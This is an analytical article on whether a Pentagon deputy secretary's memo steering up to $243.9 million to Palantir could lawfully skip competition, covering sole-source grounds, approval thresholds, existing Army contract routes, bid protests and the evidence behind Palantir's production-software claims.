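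It is also debatable whether Palantir's service is specialized enough. The company sells Foundry to ordinary businesses as a finished commercial product and benefits from the legal preference for such products. A rival could reasonably ask why the same software counts as highly specialized when the Pentagon buys it. The department could answer that the specialized part is the installation, which holds classified data and connects to weapons makers. The strength of that answer would depend on how much Palantir has built so far, which neither the company nor the department has disclosed.

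Another check applies if Palantir got its earlier contract on the single-source ground. Each justification must list any steps the agency could take to allow competition next time. Under the Department of War order, the officer must attach the old justification to the new one, and the approving official must find out whether the agency took the steps it had planned. If it did not, the new justification needs approval one level above the official who approved the old one, unless the old one was already approved at the highest level.

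### Is the need urgent?

The legal test is whether the United States would be seriously injured if the agency had to open the purchase to every supplier, not just whether munitions delays are serious. The department's guidance gives examples such as supplies needed at once after a flood and repairs a ship needs to follow its orders. Another example covers repairs to equipment that is about to fail, where the work keeps missiles able to launch or perform their missions. That sounds closer to Palantir's work, but Palantir's software helps officials understand why a factory is late.

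The case would be stronger if the existing service were about to stop and managers had come to depend on it. Officials could then buy a few more months from Palantir while they ran a competition. The law limits an urgent contract to the time needed to meet the emergency and award a competitive replacement, and to at most one year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances. Feinberg's first period of under eight months would fit, but the further 21 months for which he requested funding options would not, at least under the same contract.

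Even in an emergency, the department must ask as many suppliers for offers as it practically can. It may do so quickly and informally, but it can't go straight to Palantir just because the need is urgent.

### Mobilization, secrecy and the public interest

The memo's language is closest to the industrial mobilization ground, because Feinberg praised Palantir for helping the "defense industrial base". But the statute's purpose is to keep a supplier available. It would suit an ammunition plant that might close without government orders and would take years to reopen. Palantir has a market value in the hundreds of billions of dollars and fast-growing commercial sales, so it is not at risk of closing. The department could argue that Palantir's services are themselves a means of mobilizing industry, but it would still have to show that the award was necessary to keep Palantir available.

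The national security ground applies only if describing the agency's need to suppliers would harm national security. A list of which missiles are late would interest an enemy, but an agency can ask for software that tracks late parts without revealing which parts are late, and it can show secret details only to companies with security clearance. As with the urgency ground, the agency must still seek as many offers as it practically can. To use this ground, the department would need facts that Feinberg left out of the memo.

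The public interest ground is the broadest. It doesn't require a contracting officer's justification, or proof that the need is urgent or that Palantir is the only possible supplier. But only the head of an agency can use it, and may not delegate that power. For the defense agencies, which are the parts of the department outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, the secretary of defense has to sign the determination, so Feinberg's signature as deputy wouldn't be enough. Congress must also get written notice at least 30 days before the award, so notice of a contract signed on 30 September 2026 was due by 31 August.

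This would be the simplest lawful way to carry out a decision made by the department's leaders. It would also force the secretary to take public responsibility for the choice, so the department might prefer a more technical ground. Follow-on work would be the easiest technical ground to defend, but only for the first period.

### What the officer has to write

The statute sets out six things that a justification must contain. For Palantir's services, they would be roughly as follows:

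- **The need.** The officer would have to describe what the software must do, which Feinberg did not do in the memo.
- **The legal ground and the reasons it applies.** These could be Palantir's particular qualifications or the nature of the purchase.
- **The price.** The officer must determine that the expected cost is fair and reasonable.
- **The market survey.** The officer must describe what the department found out about other suppliers, or explain why it didn't look.
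- **Interested companies.** Any rival that asked in writing to be considered goes on this list.
- **Future competition.** The officer must say what the department might do to remove obstacles, such as getting its data into a form that other software can read.

The contracting officer signs and certifies the whole document, but technical staff and the office that wants the service must supply and certify the supporting data. The people who chose Palantir's software may therefore also provide most of the evidence that no other product would meet the need.

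An agency may not skip competition because it failed to plan ahead or because of concerns about how much money it has for purchasing. If officials knew for months that Palantir's contract was running out, for example, they could not use the resulting gap to justify excluding other bidders. An officer probably also could not skip competition on the grounds that the money would expire on 30 September, leaving no time for one.

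The agency must publish the justification on its own website and on a government-wide site within 14 days after the award, or 30 days if it relied on urgency. It must first remove trade secrets, and it must leave the document up for at least 30 days. For a single-source contract signed on 30 September, the deadline would have been 14 October. Part 6 makes an exception if publication would compromise national security, so the agency could have written a justification without publishing it.

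### Who has to approve it

For larger contracts, a more senior official must approve the justification before the award. Congress sharply raised the dollar thresholds for these approvals in Public Law 119-60, the defense authorization act of December 2025. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*, a legal commentary, describes the change as good for contractors.

Under the current statute, a contracting officer can justify a sole-source award of up to $10 million without anyone else's approval. Awards above that, up to $100 million, need approval from the competition advocate, an official whom each buying organization must appoint to promote competition and challenge barriers to it. Awards above $100 million, up to $500 million, need approval from the head of the procuring activity, who runs the buying organization. Larger awards need approval from the senior procurement executive, the agency's top purchasing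 official. The three limits used to be $500,000, $10 million and $75 million.

The published Part 6 gives yet another set of figures. The competition advocate can approve up to $20 million, and the head of the procuring activity up to $150 million. The table shows who would have to approve some possible Palantir awards.

| Possible award | Statute before December 2025 | Statute now | Published Part 6 |
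|---|---|---|---|
| One contract for $243.9 million | Senior procurement executive | Head of the procuring activity | Senior procurement executive |
| Three contracts for $81.3 million each | Senior procurement executive | Competition advocate | Head of the procuring activity |
| One contract with options to the end of 2028, about $900 million in all | Senior procurement executive | Senior procurement executive | Senior procurement executive |

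The last example assumes a constant rate of spending. It is there because, under Part 6, options, which let the government extend a contract later, count towards the total.

For the three contracts in the middle row, the statute's old figures would have required the top purchasing official to approve each one. In practice, the head of the procuring activity could already have approved them, because regulators had adjusted that limit for inflation to more than $81.3 million. Now, under the statute alone, none of the three would need approval from anyone above a competition advocate. The department could have a good reason to split the work, for example if the Army, Navy and Air Force wanted different services, but splitting a single job just to avoid a senior signature would be much harder to defend.

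Inflation adjustments also explain why the figures in Part 6 differ from those in the statute. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the lowest figure from $750,000 to $900,000, and the Department of Energy's *Model Deviation Text Updates* (2025) lists an increase in another from $100 million to $150 million. The Pentagon's purchasing policy chief signed the order adopting the new Part 6 on 18 December 2025, too early for it to reflect the new law. According to PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026), regulators proposed on 23 June 2026 to match the table to the statute, and they took comments until late July.

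A contracting officer can comply with both sets of figures by following the stricter set, because Part 6 allows a higher official to approve a smaller purchase. Relying on the statute's figures alone would be riskier, unless the department has separately told its buyers to use them. A cautious officer would therefore have sent a single $243.9 million contract to the senior procurement executive.

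The senior procurement executive for the department as a whole is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, one of the two officials whom Feinberg ordered to fund the services. The under secretary may delegate the approval, usually to an assistant secretary who is also Feinberg's subordinate. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own senior procurement executives, so if one of those branches signed the contract, the approval would normally fall to someone who had not received the memo.

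### Is the memo unlawful?

Since Feinberg named a supplier and gave no legal ground, one could argue that he broke the law by issuing the memo. The argument has four premises:

1. The department must hold a competition unless one of the seven grounds applies.
2. To rely on a ground, it must name the ground in writing and support it with evidence.
3. Feinberg ordered his officials to buy from Palantir without a competition.
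4. He neither named a ground nor gave evidence for one.

From these it is supposed to follow that the order was unlawful.

Competition is clearly the default, at least for new contracts, and Feinberg named no ground for an exception. It is less clear whether he ordered a purchase without competition. He chose the company, but his officials might use a contract that had already been competed, or an "other transaction", which falls outside most of these rules.

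The larger problem is the requirement to state the legal ground in writing. Congress placed that duty on the contracting officer and barred the award of a contract until the officer had met it, though for urgent purchases the officer may write the justification after the award. The argument works only if the law also bars a senior official from choosing a supplier before a justification exists, and Section 3204 contains no such rule. Under such a rule, officials could hardly discuss funding for any sole-source purchase until the paperwork was finished.

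Critics can reply that this defense makes the duty too easy to satisfy, because the officer signs too late to be a real check. A market survey is meant to find out whether other companies can do the work, but an officer who starts with Feinberg's answer has a reason not to find any, as do the technical staff who provide the data. The under secretary might also have to approve the justification for a purchase after being told to fund it.

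I think the critics are right about the pressure, but it doesn't make the memo itself a breach of section 3204.

An officer who found good evidence that switching suppliers would waste money could lawfully award the contract to Palantir, no matter who first suggested the company. But an order from a superior is not among the seven grounds, so an officer whose only justification was the memo would have no lawful basis for the contract, and a rival could challenge it.

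Williams was cautious too, and said the memo might only be a request for ideas. The Next Web concludes that the test is whether an officer signs a justification naming a legal ground. A signed justification would show that the department had done the required paperwork, but even a well-written one could be a defense of a decision already made. The date of the market survey would help show whether it was. Feinberg might have been acting on the survey's results if the department had asked other companies what they could offer before 4 August, but the critics' account would be more likely if it asked only afterwards.

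### How Britain justified a similar purchase

In *UK5* (2025), a public notice dated 17 December 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced that it intended to give Palantir a £240.6 million agreement without competition, and stated its ground for doing so. The amount looks close to Feinberg's $243.9 million, but it is in pounds and covers three years, from April 2026 to March 2029.

The ministry cited section 41 of the Procurement Act 2023 and two paragraphs of the act's Schedule 5. One covers purchases where there is no competition for technical reasons. The other covers existing services when changing suppliers would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. These paragraphs are similar to the American single-source ground and its rule for follow-on work.

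The ministry's stated reason was that its data analysis systems run on Palantir's architecture, which only Palantir can license and fully support. It said that with another supplier it would have to rebuild the systems, get new security approvals and retrain its staff, which would disrupt current operations and make it harder to work with NATO allies.

These reasons are plausible, but most of them result from the ministry's earlier purchases of Palantir's software. By the same reasoning, the ministry could renew the agreement indefinitely, and each renewal would make the next one easier to justify. The notice does not estimate the cost of switching, though an American officer relying on follow-on work would be expected to do so. The ministry also did not set out any plan to make competition possible in 2029.

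Still, a competitor had 13 days after the notice to read the reasons and dispute them, because the ministry could not sign before 30 December. Feinberg's memo does not name the system that the Pentagon would find hard to replace or describe the difficulties of replacing it, so outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon has equally good reasons.

### ICE and the visa-vetting system

The ICE document of October 2026 is a weaker precedent than the headlines suggest, because the sole-source award in it appears to have gone to a company other than Palantir. *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026) reported that ICE would move its visa-vetting applications to Palantir's platform after cancelling a planned competition.

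That company is Steampunk, which already ran the old system. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that ICE gave Steampunk $1.65 million to keep the system running for up to two years while ICE looked for a contractor to carry out the move. Tang found no schedule or cost for the move in the five-page document, and no assessment of why ICE had chosen Palantir.

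The forecast in HigherGov's *VSPTS (Visa Security Program Tracking System)* shows that ICE had reserved the cancelled competition for small businesses, so it wasn't a contest between Palantir and its rivals either. ICE had planned to award the contract, which Tang describes as five years of support, in late September. ICE seems to have decided on Palantir's platform separately, and then justified only the temporary contract that the decision made necessary.

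ICE may have had a good reason to choose Palantir, which had a product that already worked. Tang writes that ICE's investigators had spent more than $150 million on their own analysis platform, and that an inspector general found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it. But ICE did not make this case in the document, and did not have to, because the document was a justification for Steampunk's contract.

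As with Feinberg's memo, an agency can decide to use Palantir before there is any contract that requires a justification. By the time an officer has to write one, the remaining question may be who can support the chosen platform, rather than which platform the agency should use.

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, did prepare a justification for a Palantir agreement covering the whole department. The federal contract database, FPDS (2026), lists the agreement under both "Full and Open Competition" and "Only One Source - Other". Both labels can be technically correct, because the department used a government-wide purchasing program that the rules treat as competitive, and then considered only Palantir. The record was in the database by 13 February 2026, but the department's public notice, *Limited Sources Justification DHS Wide Palantir Blanket Purchase Agreement*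 (2026), is dated 14 May.

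## Ways to spend the money without a new competition

The department may be able to carry out Feinberg's memo without writing a new justification, because defense agencies can order Palantir's software under an existing Army contract. The department also has four other options, each with different paperwork.

| Route | What officials must justify | Who approves the lack of competition | What they must publish |
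|---|---|---|---|
| New sole-source contract | One of the seven legal grounds | For $243.9 million, the head of the procuring activity under the statute, or the senior procurement executive under the published Part 6 | Usually a notice beforehand and the justification afterwards |
| Order under an existing sole-source contract | Nothing new, if the original justification covers the work | Nobody | No separate notice |
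| Change to an existing contract | Nothing new within the contract's scope; otherwise one of the seven grounds | Nobody within scope; otherwise as for a new contract | Usually nothing within scope; otherwise as for a new contract |
| Commercial solutions opening | The choice of one proposal over others | Nobody, because the law treats it as competitive | A general invitation to send proposals |
| Other transaction | Why the work qualifies, for example as a prototype | Depends on the type and size of the agreement | No sole-source justification |

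A new sole-source contract would give rivals the best chance to object. An order under the Army's contract would probably be the quickest route.

### The Army enterprise agreement

Before July 2025, the Army got Palantir's software through 75 separate contracts. According to the Army, 15 were prime contracts and 60 were "related" contracts. The related contracts were probably mostly with resellers and weapons makers that supplied the software as part of a larger job. The Army merged all 75 into the ten-year, $10 billion enterprise agreement. Its ceiling is the highest known for any Palantir contract, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak*.

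Prices are fixed, so Palantir gets the agreed amount for an order regardless of its own costs. Other defense agencies can use the agreement too. HigherGov, which compiles federal contract records, lists a limit of $1 billion on any one order, so the whole $243.9 million would fit in a single order.

The Army announced its plan in a notice that asked companies to reply by 28 May 2025, according to G2Xchange's *Enterprise Agreement (EA) for IT Commercial Solutions*. In the notice, which BidNet Direct reproduces, the Army said it intended to negotiate with Palantir because "only Palantir can directly provide the full suite of their commercial solutions" with the necessary security authorizations. That is a fair reason to keep existing installations running under one contract, but it doesn't show that no other company could do the same work.

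The Army also promised that the agreement would "NOT substitute competition on ANY future programs" and promised to reassess it every 18 to 24 months. Counting from the award, the first review is due between the end of January and the end of July 2027, and Feinberg's first period could be over by then.

### How much the government has ordered

Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions* puts obligations under the agreement at $414.1 million, but the latest order it lists is from 30 December 2025. New orders and additions to old ones in later records bring the total to about $604 million by March 2026, or 6% of the ceiling. This is probably an underestimate, because it includes only the later orders whose figures were easy to find.

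The table shows some of the main orders. Several figures come from Voidly, a site that republishes records from USAspending, the government's official spending database.

| Order | Obligated | End date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System, for the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | $270.1 million | May 2029 | Voidly |
| Army Vantage, a data analysis platform | $68.9 million | December 2026 | Voidly |
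| Order by a "Financial Management and Comptroller" office | $62.7 million | January 2027 | HigherGov |
| Army Forces Command, "Task Order 1" | $52.0 million | September 2026 | Voidly |
| "Unified Universe of Transactions", for the whole department | $45.2 million | February 2027 | Voidly |
| Licenses and support staff for "Capability Drop 2", an Army intelligence data project | $16.5 million | March 2027 | HigherGov |
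| Trial licenses for financial operations | $2.0 million | March 2026 | HigherGov |

None of these descriptions mentions delays in munitions production. The department may be using a different order or a separate contract to pay for the work Feinberg praised.

The memo's maximum of $243.9 million fits well within the roughly $9.4 billion that was left under the ceiling in March 2026. Agencies can place orders until July 2035.

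### When an order needs no new justification

Section 3406 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets an agency place an order under an existing contract without a separate notice, competition or approval to skip competition. The agency should have dealt with competition when it signed the original contract. If it signed that contract with one company without competition, it needed one of the seven legal grounds and the usual approval, according to the U.S. Code's *Task and delivery order contracts*.

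The purchasing rules exempt an order under a sole-source contract from the competition requirements only if the original justification "adequately covers" what the agency is ordering. This wording appears in *Redline 48 CFR FAR Part 6* (2025), a comparison of the old and new rules by the law firm Schwabe.

An officer must sign a written justification for a new sole-source contract. For an order that the Army's 2025 justification covers, the officer can rely on that document, so outsiders may never see a new one. The Next Web therefore overstates the requirement when it writes that an officer must sign a written justification if the money moves.

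The officer would still have to write a statement of work that clearly specifies every task in the order. So somebody in the department would have to supply the details Feinberg left out, but wouldn't have to announce them.

### When an order goes too far

An order cannot increase the scope, period or maximum value of the contract it is issued under. The Army agreement has years and billions of dollars left, so scope is likely to be the only limit that matters.

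When a company complains that an order goes beyond the original contract, GAO, the congressional auditor, generally compares the two. It asks whether companies could reasonably have expected this type of work when the agency announced the contract. Licenses for software that flags late missile parts would very probably pass, because the Army agreement covers Palantir's commercial products in general.

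The answer would be less clear if the "services" in Feinberg's memo were mostly advice from Palantir's staff on how to run factories. Congress has separate rules for "advisory and assistance services", which normally limit an ordering contract to five years, and the Army's lasts ten. An exception applies when advice is a necessary but minor part of a larger purchase. It would usually cover engineers who install the software and train people to use it.

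### The trial at the Defense Information Systems Agency

In September 2025 an Army contracting office placed a six-month, $2 million order for Palantir "evaluation licenses" for the financial operations of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. HigherGov lists the order as sole source, with the stated reason that only one company could supply the product.

HigherGov lists the Army agreement behind the order as "Not Competed" and as a sole-source purchase, although the department said when it announced the agreement that it had solicited bids "via the internet with one received". HigherGov's summary on the same page also describes the award as "full & open", but this appears to mean only that the Army had not reserved the contract for small businesses or some other group.

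In its May 2025 notice, the Army said it would negotiate with Palantir, so the "one bid" was Palantir's offer in that negotiation. There was no competition for the agreement, which is consistent with the order's sole-source label. The label does not mean that an officer wrote a new justification for the trial.

It is harder to say whether the Army's 2025 justification covered the trial. The agreement was open to other defense agencies and sold standard Palantir products, so the licenses were almost certainly within its scope. But the Army had defended the agreement mainly as a way to simplify existing contracts and keep existing connections between systems. Finance staff trying the software for the first time may have had no such connections to keep, and another company might have been able to supply a product for the trial. The order was proper if the justification covered any defense use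 of Palantir's software, but the officer needed another ground if it covered only existing users.

Feinberg's memo is an easier case in one respect, because he described work Palantir was already doing. If that work used software the Army had brought into the agreement, the reasons from 2025 would apply fairly well, though less well to offices that had never used the software.

### Changing an existing contract

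The department could also add money or time to whatever contract already pays for Palantir's munitions work. Under *FAR Overhaul*, changes within a contract's scope are exempt from the competition rules. The exemption includes using an option if it had a price and the agency evaluated it in the original competition.

For example, if the current contract ran until December 2026 and had such an option for another six months, an officer could extend the work past 31 March with little more than a signature. Without an option, the officer would probably have to treat the extra months as a new purchase and either hold a competition or justify not holding one. The department hasn't said which contract it is using, so either case is possible.

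### Commercial solutions openings

In a commercial solutions opening, an agency publishes a broad description of a problem and invites companies to propose commercial products that might solve it. Specialists judge each proposal on its merits, and the agency can negotiate with the companies it likes. The law treats this as a competitive procedure even though companies may propose quite different products, so the agency doesn't need a sole-source justification.

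Under the law Congress passed in 2021, a contract of more than $100 million needed a written determination from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment or the acquisition chief of a military department. The department also had to notify Congress within 45 days after the award.

Palantir won $27 million through these openings in fiscal 2025, or 40% of the department's unclassified spending through them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). Most of this was a $19.6 million award for a project called Hydrant. These figures imply that the department's unclassified spending through the openings totaled about $68 million that year. The memo's maximum would be more than three times that amount.

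Larger purchases have happened, though. A record on Voidly lists $70.7 million for Maven licenses under a contract that came from such an opening, some of it probably from fiscal 2024. That order was due to end in March 2026, and by then the department had placed its much larger Maven order under the Army agreement.

A new opening would be an awkward way to carry out the memo, because openings are meant for finding products and Feinberg had already chosen one. If the department published an invitation only to give Palantir the work, other companies would have good reason to complain.

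### Other transactions

Congress created other transactions, which are exempt from most procurement law, so the department could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The department mostly uses them for research, prototypes, and production that follows a successful prototype.

A prototype agreement commonly qualifies by including a "nontraditional" defense contractor, roughly a company that hasn't recently done defense work under the full federal cost accounting standards. HigherGov lists Palantir's Army agreement as exempt from those standards, so the company might still count as nontraditional despite its size. As of 2025, the law also required officials to use competition as far as practicable, and required a written determination from a senior official for a prototype agreement above $100 million.

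Feinberg described a service already in use, which doesn't sound like a prototype. If the work began as a prototype and the department chose Palantir for it competitively, the department could still generally give Palantir the follow-on production without another competition. Neither Feinberg nor the department has said that this happened.

This route may still become more common. The law firm PilieroMazza reports that the department plans to prioritize agreements outside the ordinary purchasing rules, including other transactions.

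### Who can protest, where and by when

Only a company with a direct economic stake in the purchase can file a bid protest. That normally means a company that made an offer or would have made one if allowed. Members of Congress, watchdog groups and taxpayers cannot file a protest.

The company can usually file its protest with either the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims against the government. GAO is cheaper and normally decides within 100 days, but it can only recommend a remedy. Agencies nearly always accept its recommendations. The court can order an agency to stop.

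Companies have much less choice when they protest an order. Section 3406 allows protests against an order only if the order is worth more than $35 million or increases the scope, period or maximum value of the contract. Only GAO can hear a protest based on the order's value. A company that complains about scope can go to either GAO or the court, as Inside Government Contracts' *New FAR Rule Implements Increased Minimum Dollar Threshold for GAO’s Protest Jurisdiction* (2018) explains.

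| Purchase | GAO | Court of Federal Claims |
|---|---|---|
| New sole-source contract | Yes | Yes |
| Order of $35 million or less, within scope | No | No |
| Order of more than $35 million, within scope | Yes | No |
| Order that allegedly exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value | Yes, at any value | Yes |
| Other transaction | Mainly on whether the department could use one | Unsettled |

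The Federal Supply Schedule, a government-wide catalogue of contracts with pre-agreed prices, has different protest rules. A company can protest a Schedule order of any value at GAO, according to Pillsbury's *Differing GAO Task Order Protest Thresholds*.

A single $243.9 million order under the Army agreement would be well above $35 million, but that wouldn't help Palantir's rivals much. They aren't parties to the agreement, so they have no right to compete for orders within its scope, and GAO would probably find that they had no stake in the outcome. Their realistic argument would be that the order was outside the agreement's scope. The department would therefore gain little by splitting the money into seven orders of just under $35 million each.

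A company must normally file a complaint at GAO within 10 days of when it knew, or should have known, the reason for it. If the company objects to the terms of a solicitation, it must file before offers are due. The court has no 10-day limit, but a company that waits too long may still lose its chance there. An agency doesn't have to give separate notice of an order, so a rival might first learn of one from a spending database.

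It is almost certainly too late to challenge the Army agreement itself at GAO. A company that ignored the May 2025 notice would have had a weak case even then, because GAO generally expects a rival to have told the agency it was interested.

Congress also added a financial risk for some protesters in December 2025. If a company already doing the disputed work protests at GAO, the department may withhold up to 5% of payments to that company, according to Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025). The government keeps the money if GAO dismisses the protest for having no reasonable basis. Stephen Bacon, a lawyer quoted in the article, expected some companies to go to the court instead. The withholding rule shouldn't deter most of Palantir's rivals, because Palantir is already doing the work.

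### Could a rival have protested the memo?

GAO would almost certainly have dismissed a protest against the memo. GAO reviews solicitations, awards and proposed awards, and Feinberg's instruction to find money was none of these. A company would have to wait to protest until the department announced or made a purchase.

A rival would have a slightly better chance at the court, which can hear complaints about violations of law "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". An appeals court has interpreted this to include the early stage when an agency decides what it needs. A rival could argue that Feinberg began a procurement when he named a company and a sum.

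But the rival would have to identify a law that he broke, and the memo itself probably didn't breach the competition rules. The rival would also have to show that it might have won the work, which is hard when nobody outside the department knows what the work is. And if the department planned to use the Army agreement, its lawyers would argue that the dispute was about a proposed order, and the court usually can't hear such disputes.

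### Is one large agreement a good idea?

The best argument for the Army agreement is that the old system was wasteful. In DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*, Danielle Moyer, executive director of Army Contracting Command, said the Army sometimes buys the same product from the same company at different prices. A single agreement gives the Army larger discounts as it buys more, removes the fees that resellers and other contractors used to add, and saves officials from negotiating the same terms dozens of times.

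Army officials also said that offices can buy 50 licenses now and more later, instead of guessing how many they will need over a long contract and paying for 100. They said the Army can more easily see where it is using Palantir's software, which was difficult when Palantir was a subcontractor on another company's weapon. Moyer said the Army never has to use the agreement again once it has spent a guaranteed minimum.

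These are good reasons to standardize prices and terms, but not to stop comparing Palantir with other companies. Because the agreement includes only Palantir, no other company can compete for orders under it. If the Army had signed ordering contracts with several companies, it would normally have had to give each a fair chance at every order above $2,500 and, for orders above $5 million, tell them what it needed and how it would choose.

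Capability Drop 2 is an example of the change. In June 2025 the Army placed a $14.9 million order with Palantir for this project under a contract with several companies, all of which had a chance to compete, according to HigherGov. Only Palantir made an offer. By March 2026 the Army was ordering Palantir licenses for the project under the enterprise agreement without competition, according to HigherGov. The Army may not have lost much, since the earlier competition drew only one offer, but other companies lost the chance to make a better offer later.

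The two orders also allow a rough test of the promised savings. The first cost about $3.2 million a month, and the second would cost about the same if the Army spent its full value of $38.7 million over the year. This comparison shows no sign of a discount, but it can't rule one out because the number of licenses and support staff may have differed. A better test would need the prices, and DefenseScoop reports that much of the information about what Palantir charges the military is said to be classified.

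Four months before the agreement, the Army cancelled plans for a $10 billion software development contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). The agreement did not necessarily replace that contract, because custom software development and licenses for a finished product are different purchases, but the matching sums are suggestive and some critics may see a pattern in the timing. The Army has since used the same approach with Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, merging more than 120 purchasing actions, according to the U.S. Army.

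The Army has kept its promise about future programs at least once, on a contract close to the subject of Feinberg's memo. In September 2026 it gave a Palantir subsidiary a $48.1 million contract for software to track ammunition from production to use, replacing nine older systems. *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Palantir beat other companies in a three-phase selection that took six weeks.

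That weakens the argument that competition is too slow. Six weeks from the date of Feinberg's memo would have been 15 September, two weeks before the end of the fiscal year. The department would have needed extra time to write the requirement, and moving a running service to a new supplier is harder than starting a new service. But the department could at least have found out whether another company had a better or cheaper product.

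## Choosing the supplier before stating the need

When the Army bought its new ammunition software in September 2026, it first told companies what the software had to do. Terrill reports that the requirements included combining data from old systems that don't work together, producing sound plans and forecasts, and serving soldiers with a weak connection or none. Palantir won, but the Army could have used the same requirements to choose another company. Feinberg's memo instead "named the supplier first", as The Next Web puts it.

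Supplier-first buying means choosing a company before deciding what to buy from it. One way to spot it is to remove the company's name and check whether the document still describes a need. The Army's list would, but Feinberg's first order would only direct officials to fund up to $243.9 million of services. Feinberg does mention munitions delays when he praises Palantir, but as a problem the company already helps with, not as work the department wants done.

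Purchase records can also name a supplier without stating the need. In January 2026 a Defense Department finance office placed an order worth up to $64.6 million, which HigherGov lists as "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses". The contract file may explain what the licenses are for, but the public description does not.

### Three practices that can look the same

Officials often have a good reason to name a company early, such as wanting a department-wide standard so that every unit can share data and training. In that case they should say which product they have chosen, for what job, and who must use it. They also need to compare products carefully beforehand, because a bad standard causes problems for every unit that uses it.

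Renewing software already in use is more routine. People depend on it, so the need is real even if nobody has written it down recently. An official renewing it should still be able to name the system, count its users and say how long they will need it.

The legal preference for commercial products favors a type of product rather than a particular company. If Palantir and two rivals all sell suitable commercial software, the preference doesn't help an official choose among them.

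Feinberg's memo most resembles a renewal, since he described work Palantir was already doing. But he named no system or users, and he asked for funding options up to 21 months beyond the first period without explaining why the need would last that long. The memo doesn't look like a standard, because he didn't tell anyone to use the software. He also didn't compare a commercial product with a custom one in the passages reporters have quoted.

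### The case for paying now

Late weapons are a serious problem, and Palantir has been among those saying so. Its chief technology officer, Sankar (2025), told senators that in a major war the United States would have only "days worth of ammunition and weapons on hand". He had a commercial interest in the issue, but government auditors describe similar delays in shipbuilding. Oakley (2026), in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, testified for GAO that both Virginia-class submarines the Navy accepted in 2025 were more than three years late. Four government shipyards finished major maintenance on attack submarines on schedule only 11% of the time over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy attack submarine maintenance has been done on time just 11%* (2026).

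The Navy's 11 most recent lead ships, the first of each new type, cost at least $8 billion more than planned, according to Oakley. The memo's maximum is about 3% of that overrun, so even a small improvement could cover the cost of the software. Software can't finish an incomplete ship design or hire welders, and Feinberg was writing about munitions, but the potential savings explain why a deputy secretary might not want to wait.

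The software is also already in place. Palantir's staff have presumably connected it to the relevant databases, and managers would lose the information if the service stopped. A detailed requirement might even do harm at this stage. People often learn what they want from a new tool only by using it, so an official who specified every feature in advance could pay for the wrong ones.

These are decent reasons to fund a few more months of a tool that works. Feinberg gave no figures for this tool, so the nearest public evidence comes from other places that use Palantir's production software.

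### What the production figures measure

Palantir sells Warp Speed to manufacturers and supplies ShipOS to the Navy for building and repairing submarines. Most of the published results for Warp Speed come from a Palantir press release, a promotional article by L3Harris (2025) and an interview with both companies in Axios' *L3Harris-Palantir combo nets night vision production gains* (2025). The main figures for ShipOS come from the U.S. Navy's contract announcement, *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025).

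| Reported result | Where | Who reported it | What a buyer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 200x efficiency gain" in anticipating and responding to supply shortages | Anduril | An Anduril executive, quoted by Palantir | What Anduril measured, and the typical gain rather than the highest |
| Some decisions in hours instead of days or weeks | L3Harris night-vision goggles | The two companies, in Axios | Whether the factory made more goggles |
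| "Millions in savings" | L3Harris's work on Armed Overwatch, a military aircraft program | L3Harris | The amount, and what the software cost |
| Schedule planning cut from 160 hours of work to under 10 minutes | Electric Boat, a submarine builder | U.S. Navy | How often planners do this work |
| Reviews of materials cut from weeks to under an hour | Portsmouth Naval Shipyard | U.S. Navy | Whether repairs finished sooner |

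The first three results are company claims. The last two are somewhat more credible because they come from a government customer, but the Navy published them while announcing a $448 million investment in the same software and didn't describe how they were measured. None of the five comes from an independent evaluation, and none concerns munitions.

The companies closest to munitions have said what they hope to gain but have not published results. Ursa Major, which makes rocket motors, announced that it would use Warp Speed to build hardware faster. ExecutiveBiz reports that the head of Mercury, another defense manufacturer, expects Palantir's software to increase automation and efficiency.

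The Electric Boat figure is the most informative because it includes a starting point. A cut from 160 hours to 10 minutes is a 960-fold improvement that is hard to explain without the software. But 160 hours is four weeks' work for one person. If planners did the job every week, the software would free up about four full-time staff, a welcome saving but a tiny one compared with the cost of a submarine.

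The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* reports that the Navy puts the total labor saved in the trials at "hundreds of hours". Even 900 hours at $100 an hour would be worth only $90,000. The software could justify $448 million only if far more people used it or if better planning got submarines finished earlier. Faster scheduling might well get them finished earlier, by letting managers replan whenever a part is late. The Navy's figures cover only planning work, though, and a yard with an excellent schedule may still have too few welders to meet it.

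### Paying for results

The Navy seems to have recognized this problem when it wrote the ShipOS contract. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025), officials said much of Palantir's pay would depend on objective results, such as cutting a particular valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10. DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025) describes this as a "shared-savings" arrangement.

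The contract lasts two years and should reach 100 suppliers. After that, the shipbuilders and suppliers are supposed to find the software useful enough to pay for it themselves. "We have to prove the value," Mike Gallagher, the head of Palantir's defense business, told reporters.

That is a much better test than a press release, because a company that doubts the software can stop paying. Feinberg mentioned no such test in August. He asked officials to look for more government money after March 2027, and reporters found nothing in his memo that tied payment to results. The memo's plan would also cost more per month, at about $31 million if the department spends the full amount, compared with an average of about $19 million for ShipOS over its two years.

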